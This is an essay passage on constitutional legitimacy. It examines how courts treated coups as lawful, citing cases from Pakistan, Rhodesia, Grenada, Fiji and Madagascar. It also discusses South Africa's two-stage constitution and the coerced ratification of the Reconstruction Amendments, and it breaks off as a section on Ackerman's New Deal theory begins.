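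American lawyers reached a similar view long before. *The Doctrine of Acquiescence*, a chapter in Roger Sherman Hoar's 1917 book on constitutional conventions, collects cases in which courts upheld irregular constitutions because officials and the public had long obeyed them. Hoar concludes that acquiescence validates the constitution but not the way it was made. He quotes the jurist John Jameson, who held that a people might make an illegitimate convention's constitution valid, but that "no power human or divine" could make the convention legitimate.

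Even as a defence of continuing, Habermas's answer has a weakness that the political theorist Bonnie Honig identified. To call later changes corrections, we must already know which way the project is supposed to go. A government that strips people of rights can also say it is completing the founders' work. Habermas can reply that equal rights are the standard because people can't govern themselves without them. That seems right, but then equal rights justify the constitution, and later generations' approval matters mainly as a way to secure those rights.

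The answer also depends on how much later generations can change. The Constitution still guarantees each state the same number of votes in the Senate unless that state agrees to give them up, so a majority today can't freely correct this part of the bargain. Jefferson and Madison disagreed about whether one generation may bind another.

### An interim constitution first

Arato prefers planning for a flawed beginning to waiting for later generations to correct it. In his model, nobody claims to speak for the whole people at the start. The old regime and its opponents negotiate an interim constitution, which governs the first free election. The elected body then writes the final constitution within limits set by the negotiators and enforceable by a court.

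South Africa is his leading example. By the early 1990s the white government could no longer rule as before, and the African National Congress (ANC) couldn't overthrow it. The ANC held that only an elected assembly had the authority to write a constitution. The government feared that an assembly elected by the black majority would write whatever it liked. In 1993 the two sides compromised on an interim constitution with 34 principles that any final text would have to respect. The existing parliament, for which black South Africans couldn't vote, passed the interim constitution.

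In April 1994 all South African adults could vote for the first time. The two houses of the new parliament sat together as a Constitutional Assembly, which had two years to adopt a final text by a two-thirds majority. The ANC had won the election but fell short of two-thirds, so it needed votes from other parties. In May 1996 the assembly approved the text by 421 votes to 2, with 10 abstentions, though the Inkatha Freedom Party boycotted the process. That September the Constitutional Court refused to certify the text because parts of it broke the agreed principles. The assembly revised it, the court approved the new version in December, and it took effect in February 1997.

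South Africans chose the people who wrote their constitution but did not vote on the finished text in a referendum. The lack of a referendum may have done the constitution little harm. *The Citizen as Founder* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount 2008) points out that a yes-or-no vote on a finished draft comes too late for public discussion to shape the text. It found only limited support for the view that such votes make a constitution more legitimate or help it last.

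The two-stage process was still circular, because the negotiators of 1993 decided who would vote in 1994 without a mandate from all South Africans. They included the residents of four "homelands" that the apartheid government had declared independent in order to strip black people of South African citizenship. No earlier vote authorized this decision, but it left out far fewer people than the old rules did. The interim constitution also required much less of people than the American one had, since they would live under it for only a few years, until representatives they had elected could replace it.

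South Africa also shows that legal continuity does little to establish a constitution's authority. Kay's chain of validity runs unbroken from the apartheid parliament to the 1996 constitution, but that parliament had no right to rule the black majority and so could not pass one on. The constitution gets its democratic authority from the 1994 election.

Unelected negotiators still limited what the elected assembly could write, and a voter who wanted a constitution outside the 34 principles couldn't get one in 1996. In return, the old regime accepted an election that it was bound to lose. The principles are easier to defend than permanent limits would be, because they had no further force once the court had certified the text, and later parliaments could amend the constitution by special majorities.

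Arato stresses the importance of negotiating before the first election. In Tunisia, a broad commission agreed on the electoral rules in 2011, no party won a majority, and after more than two years of work most sides accepted the 2014 constitution as a good second best. Egypt's generals set the rules themselves and held early elections, which the Muslim Brotherhood won. The Brotherhood produced a constitution in 2012, and voters in the referendum could choose only between the text and continued emergency rule. That constitution lasted about six months. The contrast is weaker today because President Kais Saied suspended Tunisia's parliament in 2021 and replaced the constitution the following year, which suggests that a fair process doesn't protect a constitution from a strong president who takes office later.

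Arato admits that he can't prove that better processes lead to more stable constitutions, and that some imposed ones, including Japan's, became legitimate in the long run. But he warns founders that "the long run may never come". He also concedes that his model needs a rough balance of power, or at least the appearance of one. A group that can impose a constitution alone will usually do so, and outsiders who try to bring in its opponents later may be too late. In Iraq in 2005, the Americans did not press for Sunni Arabs to join the drafting until after the elections. Shia and Kurdish leaders made a deal without them, and the civil war grew much worse.

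## How courts decide that a revolution has become lawful

After a revolution, a judge hearing a case about a prisoner or a tax bill has to decide whether the new regime's orders are law, even if philosophers leave open whether it has the right to rule. In England, Parliament tried to answer this legal question in 1689, and its answer shows why courts later looked for a different one.

### The Convention of 1689

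James II fled to France in December 1688, after William of Orange had landed with a Dutch army. Only a reigning king or queen could summon a Parliament, so William sent out letters calling elections for an assembly known as a Convention. In February 1689 it offered the crown to William and his wife Mary, James's daughter. Ten days later the new king and queen assented to an act declaring that the Convention was a Parliament, although nobody had issued the proper royal writs.

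Doubts persisted, and in 1690 a Parliament that William and Mary had summoned in the normal way passed an act declaring that the Convention's acts "were and are" laws. Many Tories were willing to make those acts valid from then on, but not to concede that the acts had been valid all along. Several peers protested that Parliament couldn't sensibly enact that something had already been law.

Parliament's confirmation of the Convention's acts in 1690 could not supply the authority the Convention lacked. William and Mary had summoned that Parliament, and they had received the crown from the Convention, so if the Convention had no authority, neither did the Parliament. An earlier Convention had recalled Charles II in 1660, and the next Parliament confirmed its acts too, but on a firmer basis, because Charles claimed the crown by birth. The 1690 act did provide evidence that a newly elected House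 of Commons still supported the settlement after a year of living under it, though only a small minority of men could vote. It also established which statutes judges should apply.

### Kelsen's principle and the first coup case

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) explained how a new legal order can be valid without any authority from the old one. In his account, the chain of validity from an ordinance up to the constitution ends in a "basic norm" that lawyers have to presuppose. Bagchi (2015) stresses in *Exploring Constitutional Legitimacy* that this is the norm that people ought to follow the constitution, not the constitution itself.

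Kelsen held that a legal order is valid only if people by and large obey it. Suppose a group overthrows a monarchy by force and declares a republic. If people generally start to behave as the republic's rules require, lawyers will treat those rules as the law. If the attempt fails, they will call it treason. But Kelsen insisted that general obedience is necessary for a legal order to be valid but isn't what makes it valid.

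Pakistan's Supreme Court turned this theory into a test for coups in *State v Dosso* (1958). On 7 October, President Iskander Mirza had abrogated the constitution and declared martial law. The case concerned criminal appeals that relied on rights in the old constitution and, according to Frontline, came up for hearing on the sixth day after the coup. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir held that a successful revolution is a lawful way to change a constitution, and that a revolution succeeds if the change is effective. Peftinas (2025) points out in *Unconstitutional Legality* that the court decided this within weeks and without examining evidence. The day after the judgment, General Ayub Khan removed Mirza and sent him into exile.

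### Rhodesia

In November 1965 Ian Smith's white minority government in Southern Rhodesia declared independence from Britain to avoid majority rule. Britain called the declaration illegal, but the governor told the judges to carry on with their normal work, as the report of the Privy Council's *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (1968) records. Smith also kept them in office, so both governments could claim them as their own.

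Smith's government was holding Daniel Madzimbamuto, a political activist, without trial, and his wife Stella challenged the detention. In 1966 the Rhodesian High Court held that the government was unlawful but that the detention was valid, because someone had to keep order. The appeal judges disagreed about the government's status but found a defect in the detention order. The government corrected the defect and kept him in detention, according to *The Privy Council and the Gentle Revolution*, a law journal article on the case.

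Stella Madzimbamuto then appealed to the Privy Council in London. Lord Reid, for the majority, accepted that many governments now regarded as lawful began with coups, and that the law has to take account of this. But he held that Smith's government was not yet lawful, because Britain was still trying to regain control of Rhodesia and nobody could say whether it would succeed. Later that year, in *R v Ndhlovu*, the Rhodesian judges replied that British sanctions were certain to fail and that Smith's constitution was therefore valid.

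Both courts treated the question as a contest between the British government and Smith's. Most Rhodesians were black and had almost no say in choosing either government, but a court applying a test of effectiveness considers only whether people obey.

### Pakistan changes its mind

In March 1969 Ayub Khan handed power to Pakistan's army chief, Yahya Khan, who imposed martial law and abrogated the constitution Ayub had introduced in 1962. In *Asma Jilani v. The Government of the Punjab* (1972), a case about detention without trial under one of Yahya's regulations, the Supreme Court of Pakistan overruled *Dosso* and held that Yahya's rule had been illegal throughout.

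The judges gave two main reasons. Munir had mistaken a theory about law for a rule that judges should apply, although Kelsen had tried to keep law and force separate. He had also borrowed from the rules for recognizing foreign governments, but those rules don't settle who may rule inside a country. Judge Yaqub Ali added that a usurper may silence the people and the courts by force for a time, but his order stays illegal, and the state should try him for treason as soon as he loses control.

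The court said this only after Yahya had been out of power for four months. It was also less hostile to successful coups than it sounded. The constitution it upheld against Yahya had come from Ayub, who had also taken power with the army's help. The judges said that Ayub's constitution and the laws made under it had become fully lawful because the courts had applied them for years without question. They therefore still allowed a coup to produce valid law, but based that validity on the acquiescence of judges, whereas *Dosso* had based it on the army's control.

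### Acceptance or fear

Other courts began to ask whether the population had acquiesced. In *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001), Fiji's Court of Appeal reviewed several of these cases, including one from the Seychelles in 1981. A taxpayer there argued that he owed nothing under decrees issued after a 1977 coup. The court held that the people had accepted the new government, and one judge said that its legitimacy therefore went back to its first day. As in agency law, such backdating can settle what the taxpayer owes without giving the plotters a right to seize power.

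Another of the Seychelles judges wrote that courts had recognized obedience as a form of ratification. But people also obey governments they fear, and this was the main issue in *Mitchell v Director of Public Prosecutions*, which Grenada's Court of Appeal decided in 1985. Maurice Bishop had taken power in a 1979 coup and suspended the constitution. In 1983 soldiers killed him in a second coup, and American and Caribbean forces invaded. When the authorities charged the second coup's leaders with murder, the defendants argued that the trial court was unlawful because Bishop's government had created it.

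Haynes, the court's president, held that a revolutionary government becomes lawful only if it meets four conditions:

1. The revolution succeeded, so that the government is firmly established and has no rival.
2. Its rule is effective, in that people by and large obey it.
3. They obey because they accept and support it, and not merely out of coercion or fear of force.
4. The regime does not appear oppressive and undemocratic.

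Approval by a real majority of the people was enough, and it could come at the start or later, expressly or tacitly. A general election, a referendum or opinion polls could show it, but even a well-informed witness's statement that the people supported the regime could not. Bishop had governed for more than four years without holding an election, and Haynes found the proof of approval insufficient, though one of his colleagues thought the regime had become lawful. The court still allowed the trial to go ahead, on grounds of necessity.

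In *Mokotso v King Moshoeshoe II* (1989), Lesotho's chief justice, Cullinan, agreed with Haynes that the new regime must prove its case. But he thought that even unwilling obedience should count once it had become a habit, although it would take longer to become one. On that basis he held that a prime minister who had lost an election in 1970, seized power and ruled for sixteen years had established a valid legal order. This rule gives a harsh government a reason to stay in power until people obey it out of habit.

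### Fiji's nine points

In May 2000 armed men led by George Speight stormed Fiji's parliament and took the prime minister hostage. The head of the military, Frank Bainimarama, took control, declared the 1997 constitution abrogated, and later handed over to an interim civilian government. Chandrika Prasad, an ordinary citizen, asked the High Court to declare that the constitution was still in force, and won. The interim government appealed and asked the Court of Appeal of Fiji to rule that it had become the legal government. The judges knew of no other case in which a country's new rulers had requested such a ruling themselves. They set out nine points:

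1. The government must prove that it is firmly in control with the express or tacit agreement of the population as a whole.
2. It must prove this to a high civil standard.
3. The overthrow must have succeeded, so that the government is established administratively and has no rival.
4. A rival need not be using force. An elected government that is willing to return also counts.
5. People must be doing what the government requires, but obedience to laws carried over from the old order proves little.
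6. They must obey out of acceptance and support, as distinct from tacit submission to coercion or fear of force.
7. The length of time in control is relevant, since a longer period makes acceptance more likely.
8. Elections are powerful evidence. A regime without elected representatives will find it harder to show acquiescence.
9. The court judges all this as things stand at the hearing.

The court left out Haynes's fourth condition because it thought the condition concerned a government's legitimacy, not its legality. Under the court's test, an oppressive government could in principle be the lawful one, so even if the interim government had won, the ruling would not have shown that it had a moral right to rule.

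The government's witnesses were nearly all officials. Bainimarama swore that most Fijians accepted the new administration, but the judges refused to rely on his belief alone. Prasad's lawyers filed five volumes of statements from trade unions, religious bodies, women's groups and others. These described a minister cancelling a peace rally less than 48 hours before it was due to begin, and officials forbidding civil servants to wear blue in support of democracy. The police had questioned one man for two and a half hours because he had asked people to stay at home in protest on the day the hearing opened. The ousted coalition said it still had the support of at least 44 of the 71 members of the lower house.

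Tax and land offices had worked normally throughout, but the judges thought this was very weak evidence of acquiescence. They held that the government had failed to prove it and that the 1997 constitution remained in force.

Like Bainimarama, the organizations' leaders couldn't report what a whole population thought, but this didn't matter because the regime, not Prasad, had the burden of proof. That burden makes the test much closer to Simmons's conditions for tacit consent than to Kelsen's principle, because a government that bans protest can't use the resulting silence as evidence of consent. The seventh point partly removes this safeguard, since a regime that fails the test after seven months may pass it after seven years without having allowed anyone to object.

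The interim government had promised to work for a return to constitutional rule if it lost in court, and Fiji held an election later in 2001. Bainimarama seized power again in December 2006. In *Qarase v. Bainimarama* (2008), his side argued that the president could ratify the takeover afterwards, and the High Court agreed. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in April 2009. The next day the president abrogated the constitution and dismissed every judge. Bainimarama's government issued a new constitution in 2013. In 2025 Fiji's Supreme Court advised that this constitution was legally effective, though the court lowered the majorities needed to amend it. By then Fijians had voted in three elections under it and removed Bainimarama from office at the last one.

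### The cost of recognition and the cost of refusal

Fieldsend, a Rhodesian appeal judge, warned that nothing encourages instability more than revolutionaries knowing that they will be entitled to the judges' full support if they succeed. Haynes agreed, and hoped that refusing this support might deter some ambitious officers.

Tests of acquiescence weaken this objection but don't remove it. Plotters have less to gain from a coup if they must win people over as well as hold the capital, but they can still expect eventual recognition. Peftinas finds that none of these courts denied that a revolution could become lawful. The judges disagreed mainly about how soon this could happen and what evidence it required.

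Courts can harm ordinary people by refusing to recognize the acts of an illegal government. *De Facto Officials and Usurpers*, a comment on *Adams v Adams*, recounts how an English court refused to recognize a Rhodesian divorce because the judge who granted it had taken office after the declaration of independence. The couple therefore remained married in English law. If judges applied that reasoning to every marriage, land sale and burglary conviction under an illegal government, daily life would become unworkable for people who had no part in the coup.

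### The doctrine of necessity

Judges can avoid most of this harm by upholding particular acts without recognizing the government behind them. After the American Civil War, the US Supreme Court generally treated the Confederate states' ordinary acts as valid, including those on marriages, contracts and inheritance, as long as they didn't support the rebellion. Lord Pearce, who dissented in the Rhodesian case, would have enforced a usurper's acts if they were reasonably required for the orderly running of the state, left citizens' rights under the lawful constitution intact, and didn't directly help the usurpation. His colleagues rejected this test, but the judges in *Prasad* adopted it.

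The same doctrine can excuse emergency action that the constitution doesn't allow. Haynes set five conditions for this:

1. Exceptional circumstances that the constitution doesn't provide for must require immediate action to protect some vital function of the state.
2. No other course is reasonably available.
3. The action is reasonably necessary for peace, order and good government, and goes no further than that.
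4. It does not impair citizens' just rights under the constitution.
5. Its sole effect and intention is not to strengthen the revolution.

The excuse of necessity also ends when the emergency does. A neighbour may break your window to turn off a burst pipe while you are away, but he can't keep the house. The judges in *Prasad* held that Bainimarama could have done whatever was needed to free the hostages and restore order, but necessity could never authorize him to abolish the constitution.

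Necessity seems the best answer to the problem in *Adams*, because the divorce would stand and the regime would gain no legal right to rule from it. It works less well when judges apply it to the takeover itself. After General Zia-ul-Haq's coup in 1977, Pakistan's Supreme Court again denied that effectiveness alone makes a regime lawful, but it upheld his martial law as a temporary departure from the constitution. Zia had promised elections within ninety days but stayed in power until he died in 1988. Peftinas would limit the doctrine to cases where following the constitution would leave the state unable to function, which would rule out most coups.

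### Madagascar's court in 2025

Courts don't always apply these tests, even to a coup that is only hours old. On 14 October 2025, after weeks of youth-led protests in Madagascar, 130 members of parliament voted to impeach President Andry Rajoelina, who had left the country. Colonel Michael Randrianirina then announced that his army unit had taken power. International IDEA's *Military takes power as President Rajoelina is impeached* (2025) records that he also suspended the constitution and the High Constitutional Court, though he later let the court operate.

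That same day the court invited Randrianirina to serve as president. According to Reuters' *Madagascar's top court invites army colonel to serve as president* (2025), it reasoned that Rajoelina had left and could not perform his duties. That explains the vacancy but not the choice of a colonel to fill it. The Institute for Security Studies points out that the constitution gives a vacant presidency to the president of the Senate. The protests might have been some evidence of popular support, but the court's stated reason did not depend on whether people accepted the army's rule.

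The ruling still had practical effects. The African Union suspended Madagascar for an unconstitutional change of government, but the southern African regional bloc did not, because the court had handed over the power. The Institute for Security Studies (2026) reports that Randrianirina has cited the ruling to argue that there was no coup. He suspended the constitution in October 2025, and in December his government replaced three of the court's judges, who denied that they had resigned. In May 2026 the court refused an opposition lawmaker's request to remove him for violating the constitution, because the request didn't meet the constitution's requirements for removing a head of state (Africanews, *Madagascar's top court dismisses lawmaker's bid to oust military ruler*, 2026).

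## Ratification under threat in the Reconstruction Amendments

A court can uphold a marriage or a land sale made under an irregular government without accepting that government's right to rule. A constitutional amendment is harder to treat this way because everyone in the country has to live under it. Between 1865 and 1870 the United States added three amendments to its Constitution, with ratifications from Southern state governments that the president, the army and Congress had set up after the Civil War. Congress obtained many of these ratifications by threat. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, the Fourteenth made nearly everyone born in the country a citizen and promised equal protection of the laws, and the Fifteenth banned racial discrimination in voting.

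### Counted but not seated

Under Article V of the Constitution, two-thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, which becomes law once three-quarters of the states ratify it. Abraham Lincoln had fought the war on the theory that the eleven Confederate states had never legally left the Union, so they still counted among the 36 states in 1865, and 27 states had to ratify.

Congress proposed the Thirteenth Amendment in January 1865, while the South was still at war. After the Confederacy surrendered, President Andrew Johnson appointed governors for the defeated states, had them organize new governments, and pressed those governments to ratify the amendment. On 18 December, Secretary of State William Seward proclaimed that 27 states had ratified it, eight of them formerly Confederate. Two weeks earlier, both houses of Congress had refused to seat the members those eight states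 had elected.

Congress had reasons to distrust the new Southern governments. Southern legislatures had passed "Black Codes", which used vagrancy and labour laws to bring back something close to slavery, and the men elected to Congress from the South included the Confederacy's former vice president. Each enslaved person had counted as three-fifths of a person in the allocation of House seats. Freed people would count in full, even though they couldn't vote, so abolition would give the South about fifteen more seats.

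Congress proposed the Fourteenth Amendment in June 1866, by 120 votes in the House and 33 in the Senate. With the Southern members seated, it would have needed 162 and 48, according to *Originalism and the Ratification of the Fourteenth Amendment* (Colby, 2013). Ten of the eleven former Confederate states then rejected it, several unanimously. Tennessee ratified it, but only after officials arrested opponents and dragged them into the chamber to make up a quorum. Congress readmitted the state within weeks.

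The Reconstruction Act of 2 March 1867 declared that ten of the eleven former Confederate states had no legal governments and placed them under military rule. Seven of those governments had helped to ratify the Thirteenth Amendment. To regain representation in Congress, a state had to write a new constitution, let Black men vote and ratify the Fourteenth Amendment.

Nebraska's admission had raised the number of states to 37, so 28 had to ratify the Fourteenth Amendment. Ohio and New Jersey voted to withdraw their ratifications in early 1868, as new Southern legislatures began to ratify. On 20 July Seward listed 29 states as having ratified, including Ohio and New Jersey, but doubted whether their withdrawals were valid. On 21 July Congress counted both states and declared the amendment ratified. Georgia ratified the same day, which brought the total to 28 even without Ohio and New Jersey.

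Crum (2022), in *The Lawfulness of the Fifteenth Amendment*, shows that this amendment had the most complicated history of the three. Congress proposed it in February 1869. Mississippi, Texas and Virginia were still waiting for readmission, and in April Congress required them to ratify it too. Georgia had already returned, but its legislature then expelled 28 Black members, and in March 1869 it rejected the amendment. In December Congress put the state back under military oversight and made ratification a condition of its second return. The army helped reseat the Black members, and Georgia ratified in February 1870.

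There were irregularities in the North as well. New York ratified in April 1869 and voted to withdraw its ratification the following January, after Democrats won an election. In Indiana, Democratic legislators resigned to prevent a quorum. The lower house voted anyway with 57 of its 100 members present, though the state constitution required two-thirds. When Secretary of State Hamilton Fish proclaimed the amendment on 30 March 1870, he counted New York and Indiana but not Georgia.

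| | Thirteenth (1865) | Fourteenth (1868) | Fifteenth (1870) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in the Union | 36 | 37 | 37 |
| Ratifications needed | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| Ratifications in the final proclamation | 27 | 30 | 29 |
| From former Confederate states | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| From states that Congress had required to ratify | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| From states that had voted to withdraw | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If three-fourths of all the states had to ratify, the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments both depended on ratifications that Congress had demanded under threat. The Fourteenth needed at least five of the seven demanded, and the Fifteenth needed at least two of those demanded for it.

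### Which states had to agree

Radical Republicans such as Senator Charles Sumner proposed to count only the states that had stayed loyal. Ratification would then require 19 of 25 states, and 19 had ratified the Fourteenth Amendment by mid-February 1867. By this count, the amendment was law before the Reconstruction Act passed and about a year before Ohio and New Jersey voted to rescind their ratifications, so the Southern ratifications were legally unnecessary. *America's Constitution* (Amar 2005) treats this as a sound reading of Article V and points out that Congress had already refused to count Southern votes in the 1864 presidential election.

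But neither Seward nor Congress officially adopted the loyal-states count. Lincoln left the question open in his last public speech, though he warned that such a ratification would be "questionable, and sure to be persistently questioned". Crum adds that the Fifteenth Amendment barely passes under this count. By 1870 it required 20 of 26 loyal states, and only 18 had ratified without dispute, so the amendment needed both New York and Indiana. Amar thinks a state may withdraw its ratification until enough others have ratified, which would leave the amendment one state short. Crum counts both states, arguing that a ratification is final and that Congress's decision to count Indiana settles the matter.

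The loyal-states count is also a poor account of consent. Most Black Americans lived in the South and had not rebelled, but the count excludes them because of what their white neighbours' governments had done.

Amar's other argument counts every state in the total. Article IV of the Constitution guarantees each state a republican form of government, and in *Luther v. Borden* (1849) the Supreme Court had left Congress to decide which of two rival Rhode Island governments was legitimate. Sumner told the Senate in 1866 that South Carolina denied the vote to 412,408 citizens, nearly two-thirds of its people. Most Northern states excluded Black men too, but in most of those states Black people made up 2 per cent or less of the population. On this argument, a state that denied the vote to so many free men was not a republic, and Congress could refuse to seat its senators and representatives until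 it became one.

If these governments weren't republican, it is hard to see how they could validly ratify the Thirteenth Amendment. Amar answers with the analogy of an election in which one candidate's allies destroy some of the ballots. If their candidate wins, Congress may refuse to seat him, but if his opponent wins anyway, the result can stand. Freed people would certainly have voted to end slavery, so excluding them can't have produced the white legislatures' votes for abolition. It may well have produced those legislatures' votes against the Fourteenth Amendment. This is a good reason to treat the two results differently, but it relies on how freed people would have voted, which is only hypothetical consent.

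The line between republics and other states is also unclear. No state let women vote. Maryland stayed in the Union and rejected the Fourteenth Amendment, and 22.5 per cent of its population was Black, not far below the share in the Southern states with the smallest Black populations.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee of republican government explains why Congress could insist on Black suffrage better than why it could tell the new legislatures what to ratify. Once a state had a republican government, it should have been free to reject the amendment. Amar replies that ratification was a credible sign of good faith, because a state could later repeal a promise in its own constitution but couldn't repeal a federal amendment alone. He adds that the amendment protected republican government itself, whereas demanding that the South accept, say, a tariff would have been an abuse. Both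 points show that Congress had a decent reason for its demand, but they don't make ratification voluntary.

### Whether a threat voids a ratification

Harrison (2001), in *The Lawfulness of the Reconstruction Amendments*, defends only the legal validity of the amendments, and accepts that Congress may have broken the law in getting them ratified. He relies on the principle that a government in actual control can bind its state even if it had no right to take power. He doubts that threats really extorted the ratifications, but argues that it wouldn't matter if they had, because Article V contains no exception for threats. By Crum's account, he compares the ratifications to peace treaties, which have traditionally bound the loser however little choice it had. (Modern law voids a treaty obtained by unlawful force, but that rule came much later.)

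Harrison cares most about certainty. People need to know what their constitution says, and they couldn't if every ratification were open to an inquiry into the pressures behind it.

The word "control" is a problem for Harrison's argument. Under the Reconstruction Acts, military commanders removed uncooperative state officials, including several governors. Where the army made the final decision, it arguably ratified the amendment and the legislature only recorded it. The principle also applies regardless of an amendment's content, so an amendment protecting slavery would have been valid if the Confederacy had won the war and forced Northern legislatures to ratify it. Harrison can accept this because he is explaining why the amendments are law, but his defence therefore gives them no moral authority.

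### What the voters approved

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman holds that Americans can change their constitution through sustained electoral politics outside Article V. He thinks the critics are right about the procedure, and he finds it very hard to justify counting the Southern governments' ratifications of the Thirteenth Amendment but excluding their states from Congress when it proposed the Fourteenth. In his view, voters' support for the Fourteenth made up for the flawed procedure. Republicans campaigned on it in 1866 and won by a landslide, and Ulysses Grant's election as president in 1868 consolidated the change.

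The election of 1866 mainly shows what Northern white men wanted. The election of 1868 is better evidence, because Black Southerners voted in it and gave Grant his majority of the popular vote. But Congress didn't propose the Fifteenth Amendment until the following February, so, as Crum points out, the 1868 election can't have settled that one. Ackerman can't easily choose a later date either, because white Democrats were soon regaining control of the South. The legal scholar Michael McConnell has argued that their victory also meets Ackerman's criteria. If he is right, popular politics ratified both the amendments and the reversal of much of what they had achieved.

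Colby uses the same history against originalism, the view that judges should give the Constitution the meaning it had when it was adopted. Originalists usually argue that a large majority of the people agreed to that meaning, so unelected judges may not substitute another. But no Democrat in Congress voted for the Fourteenth Amendment, and Southern states ratified it under military rule. This argument therefore fails for the amendment on which much of modern constitutional law depends.

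Colby doesn't want judges to stop enforcing the Fourteenth Amendment. He thinks its authority today comes from its moral force and near-universal acceptance, and he cites a 1994 poll in which 87 per cent of Americans approved of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation. If he is right, Americans have accepted the amendment as judges now read it, and their acceptance doesn't support the originalist case for its 1868 meaning. Originalists could still appeal to something other than popular consent, such as Harrison's concern for certainty, but Colby's objection to the argument from consent seems very strong.

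### Who was coerced

The governor of North Carolina wrote of the Fourteenth Amendment in July 1866 that "no Southern State, where the people are free to vote, will adopt it". By "the people" he must have meant white people, since nobody else in the state could vote. White voters had elected all the legislatures that rejected the amendment. Yet Black people were a majority in South Carolina and Mississippi, and almost half the population in Louisiana, Alabama, Georgia and Florida. South Carolina's lower house rejected the amendment by 95 votes to 1, but that vote is almost no evidence of what most South Carolinians thought.

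The Reconstruction Act gave Black men the vote, and between 70 and 90 per cent of them turned out. They became the effective majority of voters in five states. The legislatures that ratified under threat in 1868 therefore represented much more of the population than those that had freely refused.

Suppose two sisters own a house, and one has locked the other in the cellar. A neighbour breaks down the cellar door, shuts off the water, and says he will turn it back on when the owners agree never to lock anyone up again. The freed sister agrees at once, and he counts her answer as the household's. The sister who locked her up complains that he extorted the agreement. She is right that she didn't consent. But any refusal she gave while she alone spoke for the house wasn't the household's either, and the agreement has the support of the owner she had silenced.

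The coerced ratification may in this way have expressed more consent than a free one would have. It still fails the test of freedom to refuse, because a state whose legislature voted no would have stayed under military rule. A yes vote alone is therefore not enough to show that the new voters wanted the amendment.

The Fifteenth Amendment provides better evidence. Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina ratified it in 1869, when they were already back in Congress and faced no such condition. Crum calls it the first constitutional provision whose ratification was clearly due to the votes of Black men. All six states had ratified by 16 November, and Congress didn't put Georgia back under military oversight until December. This counts against the view of the historian David Kyvig, quoted by Crum, that these states no doubt felt pressure after watching Georgia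 lose its self-government. They had already seen Congress turn Georgia's members away, but that was a milder warning. Tennessee rejected the amendment that same November and kept its seats in Congress.

### The electorate that Congress made

Whoever imposes a settlement can usually determine the result of a ratification vote by deciding who may vote. The Reconstruction Act gave the vote to Black men, whom Republicans expected to support them, and took it from many former Confederates, including more than 47,000 in five states. This disenfranchisement helped make Black men a majority of the voters in Alabama, Florida and Louisiana, where Black people were slightly less than half the population.

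Giving Black men the vote is much easier to defend than taking it from former Confederates. Black men had a claim to the vote however they would use it, and they had wanted equal rights before Congress gave it to them. Excluding men who had fought to break up the Union may have been a reasonable precaution, but it left them no way to consent. Women of both races were also excluded, so at most the ratifications had the consent of Black men and of those white men who could vote and supported the amendments.

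New Jersey shows how an amendment can give the vote to people who then support it. The state's Democratic legislature rejected the Fifteenth Amendment twice. When the amendment came into force anyway, the state gained about 4,200 potential Black voters. Democrats had carried it by 2,800 votes in 1868. Republicans won control, and the legislature ratified in February 1871. Crum thinks the new voters may have made the difference. They could vote only because the amendment was already law, so their approval could hardly have made it law. But their approval is better evidence of what the state's people wanted than two votes by a legislature that no Black resident had helped to elect.

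### What carries the amendments' authority

Both major parties accepted all three amendments in 1872, and Harrison regards the political question of their validity as settled from then on. But white Southerners still defeated the purpose of the Fifteenth Amendment, using violence and fraud, and later poll taxes and literacy tests, to keep most Black men from voting. Many Black Southerners couldn't vote again until after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Pillsbury replied in *The War Amendments* to an article that disputed even the amendment's validity, claiming that it had never become part of the Constitution.

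In *Leser v. Garnett* (1922), the Supreme Court refused to consider the suggestion that the Fifteenth Amendment was in effect a war measure "which has been validated by acquiescence". The Court nevertheless noted that the amendment had been "recognized and acted on for half a century". For much of that time, officials across the South had tried to evade it. If its authority had depended on acceptance by the people it restrained, it would have been weakest when Black citizens most needed it. The later collapse of Black voting shows how little the consent that Black voters gave in the 1860s could protect them once federal enforcement had ended, though it doesn't cancel that consent.

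These particular texts are law because they were adopted legally. Their justice alone wouldn't make them law, since Congress could have written many other just amendments. Each legal defence requires at least one disputed assumption, but Harrison's and Crum's are reasonable, and nobody seriously proposes to strike the amendments out. But legality can't explain why the South owed the amendments respect, because the same rules could have validated an amendment protecting slavery.

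Justice explains most of why the Reconstruction Amendments are legitimate despite being ratified under threat. No legislature had a right to keep people enslaved or to deny them equal citizenship, so the white legislatures had no right to refuse. Their consent wasn't needed, just as a court doesn't need a debtor's consent to make her pay. This argument covers abolition, equal protection and the vote. It works less well for other parts of the Fourteenth Amendment, such as the cancellation of the Confederate war debt and the ban on many former Confederates holding office, which fair-minded people could have decided differently. For those clauses it matters more that the new electorate supported the legislatures that ratified them.

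Anyone who imposes a settlement will call it just, so the claim needs support from someone else. During Reconstruction, that support came from the people the old order had excluded. Black men voted in very large numbers as soon as they could, and in six states, legislatures they had helped elect ratified the Fifteenth Amendment when Congress was no longer forcing them to.

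## Ratification by elections in the New Deal

In the 1930s the federal government took on wide powers over wages, farming and pensions without a constitutional amendment permitting it. Bruce Ackerman argues that voters changed the Constitution by re-electing Franklin Roosevelt. He thinks voters had also made up for the flawed ratification of the Fourteenth Amendment. In that case, however, there was a written amendment, which Southern legislatures ratified under threat.

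In The New Republic's *New Deals*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein summarizes the theory as Ackerman presented it in 1991. In normal politics, people mostly get on with their private lives and leave decisions to their representatives. On rare occasions, which Ackerman calls constitutional moments, a mobilized public settles a basic question. He counted three: the founding, Reconstruction and the New Deal. A decision the people make in one of these moments has the authority of a formal amendment, so judges must follow it until the people change their minds in another.

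Ackerman (2007) argues in *The Living Constitution* that Americans didn't simply amend the Constitution because the amendment procedure suits a people who think of themselves first as New Yorkers or Georgians. Americans have since become one nation, but the states still control amendments. Roosevelt complained in 1937 that thirteen states with 5 per cent of the voters could block an amendment.

### From deadlock to retreat

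Ackerman, quoted in *This Is Not a Constitutional Moment* (2026), names five phases of constitutional change: signalling, proposing, triggering, ratifying and consolidating.

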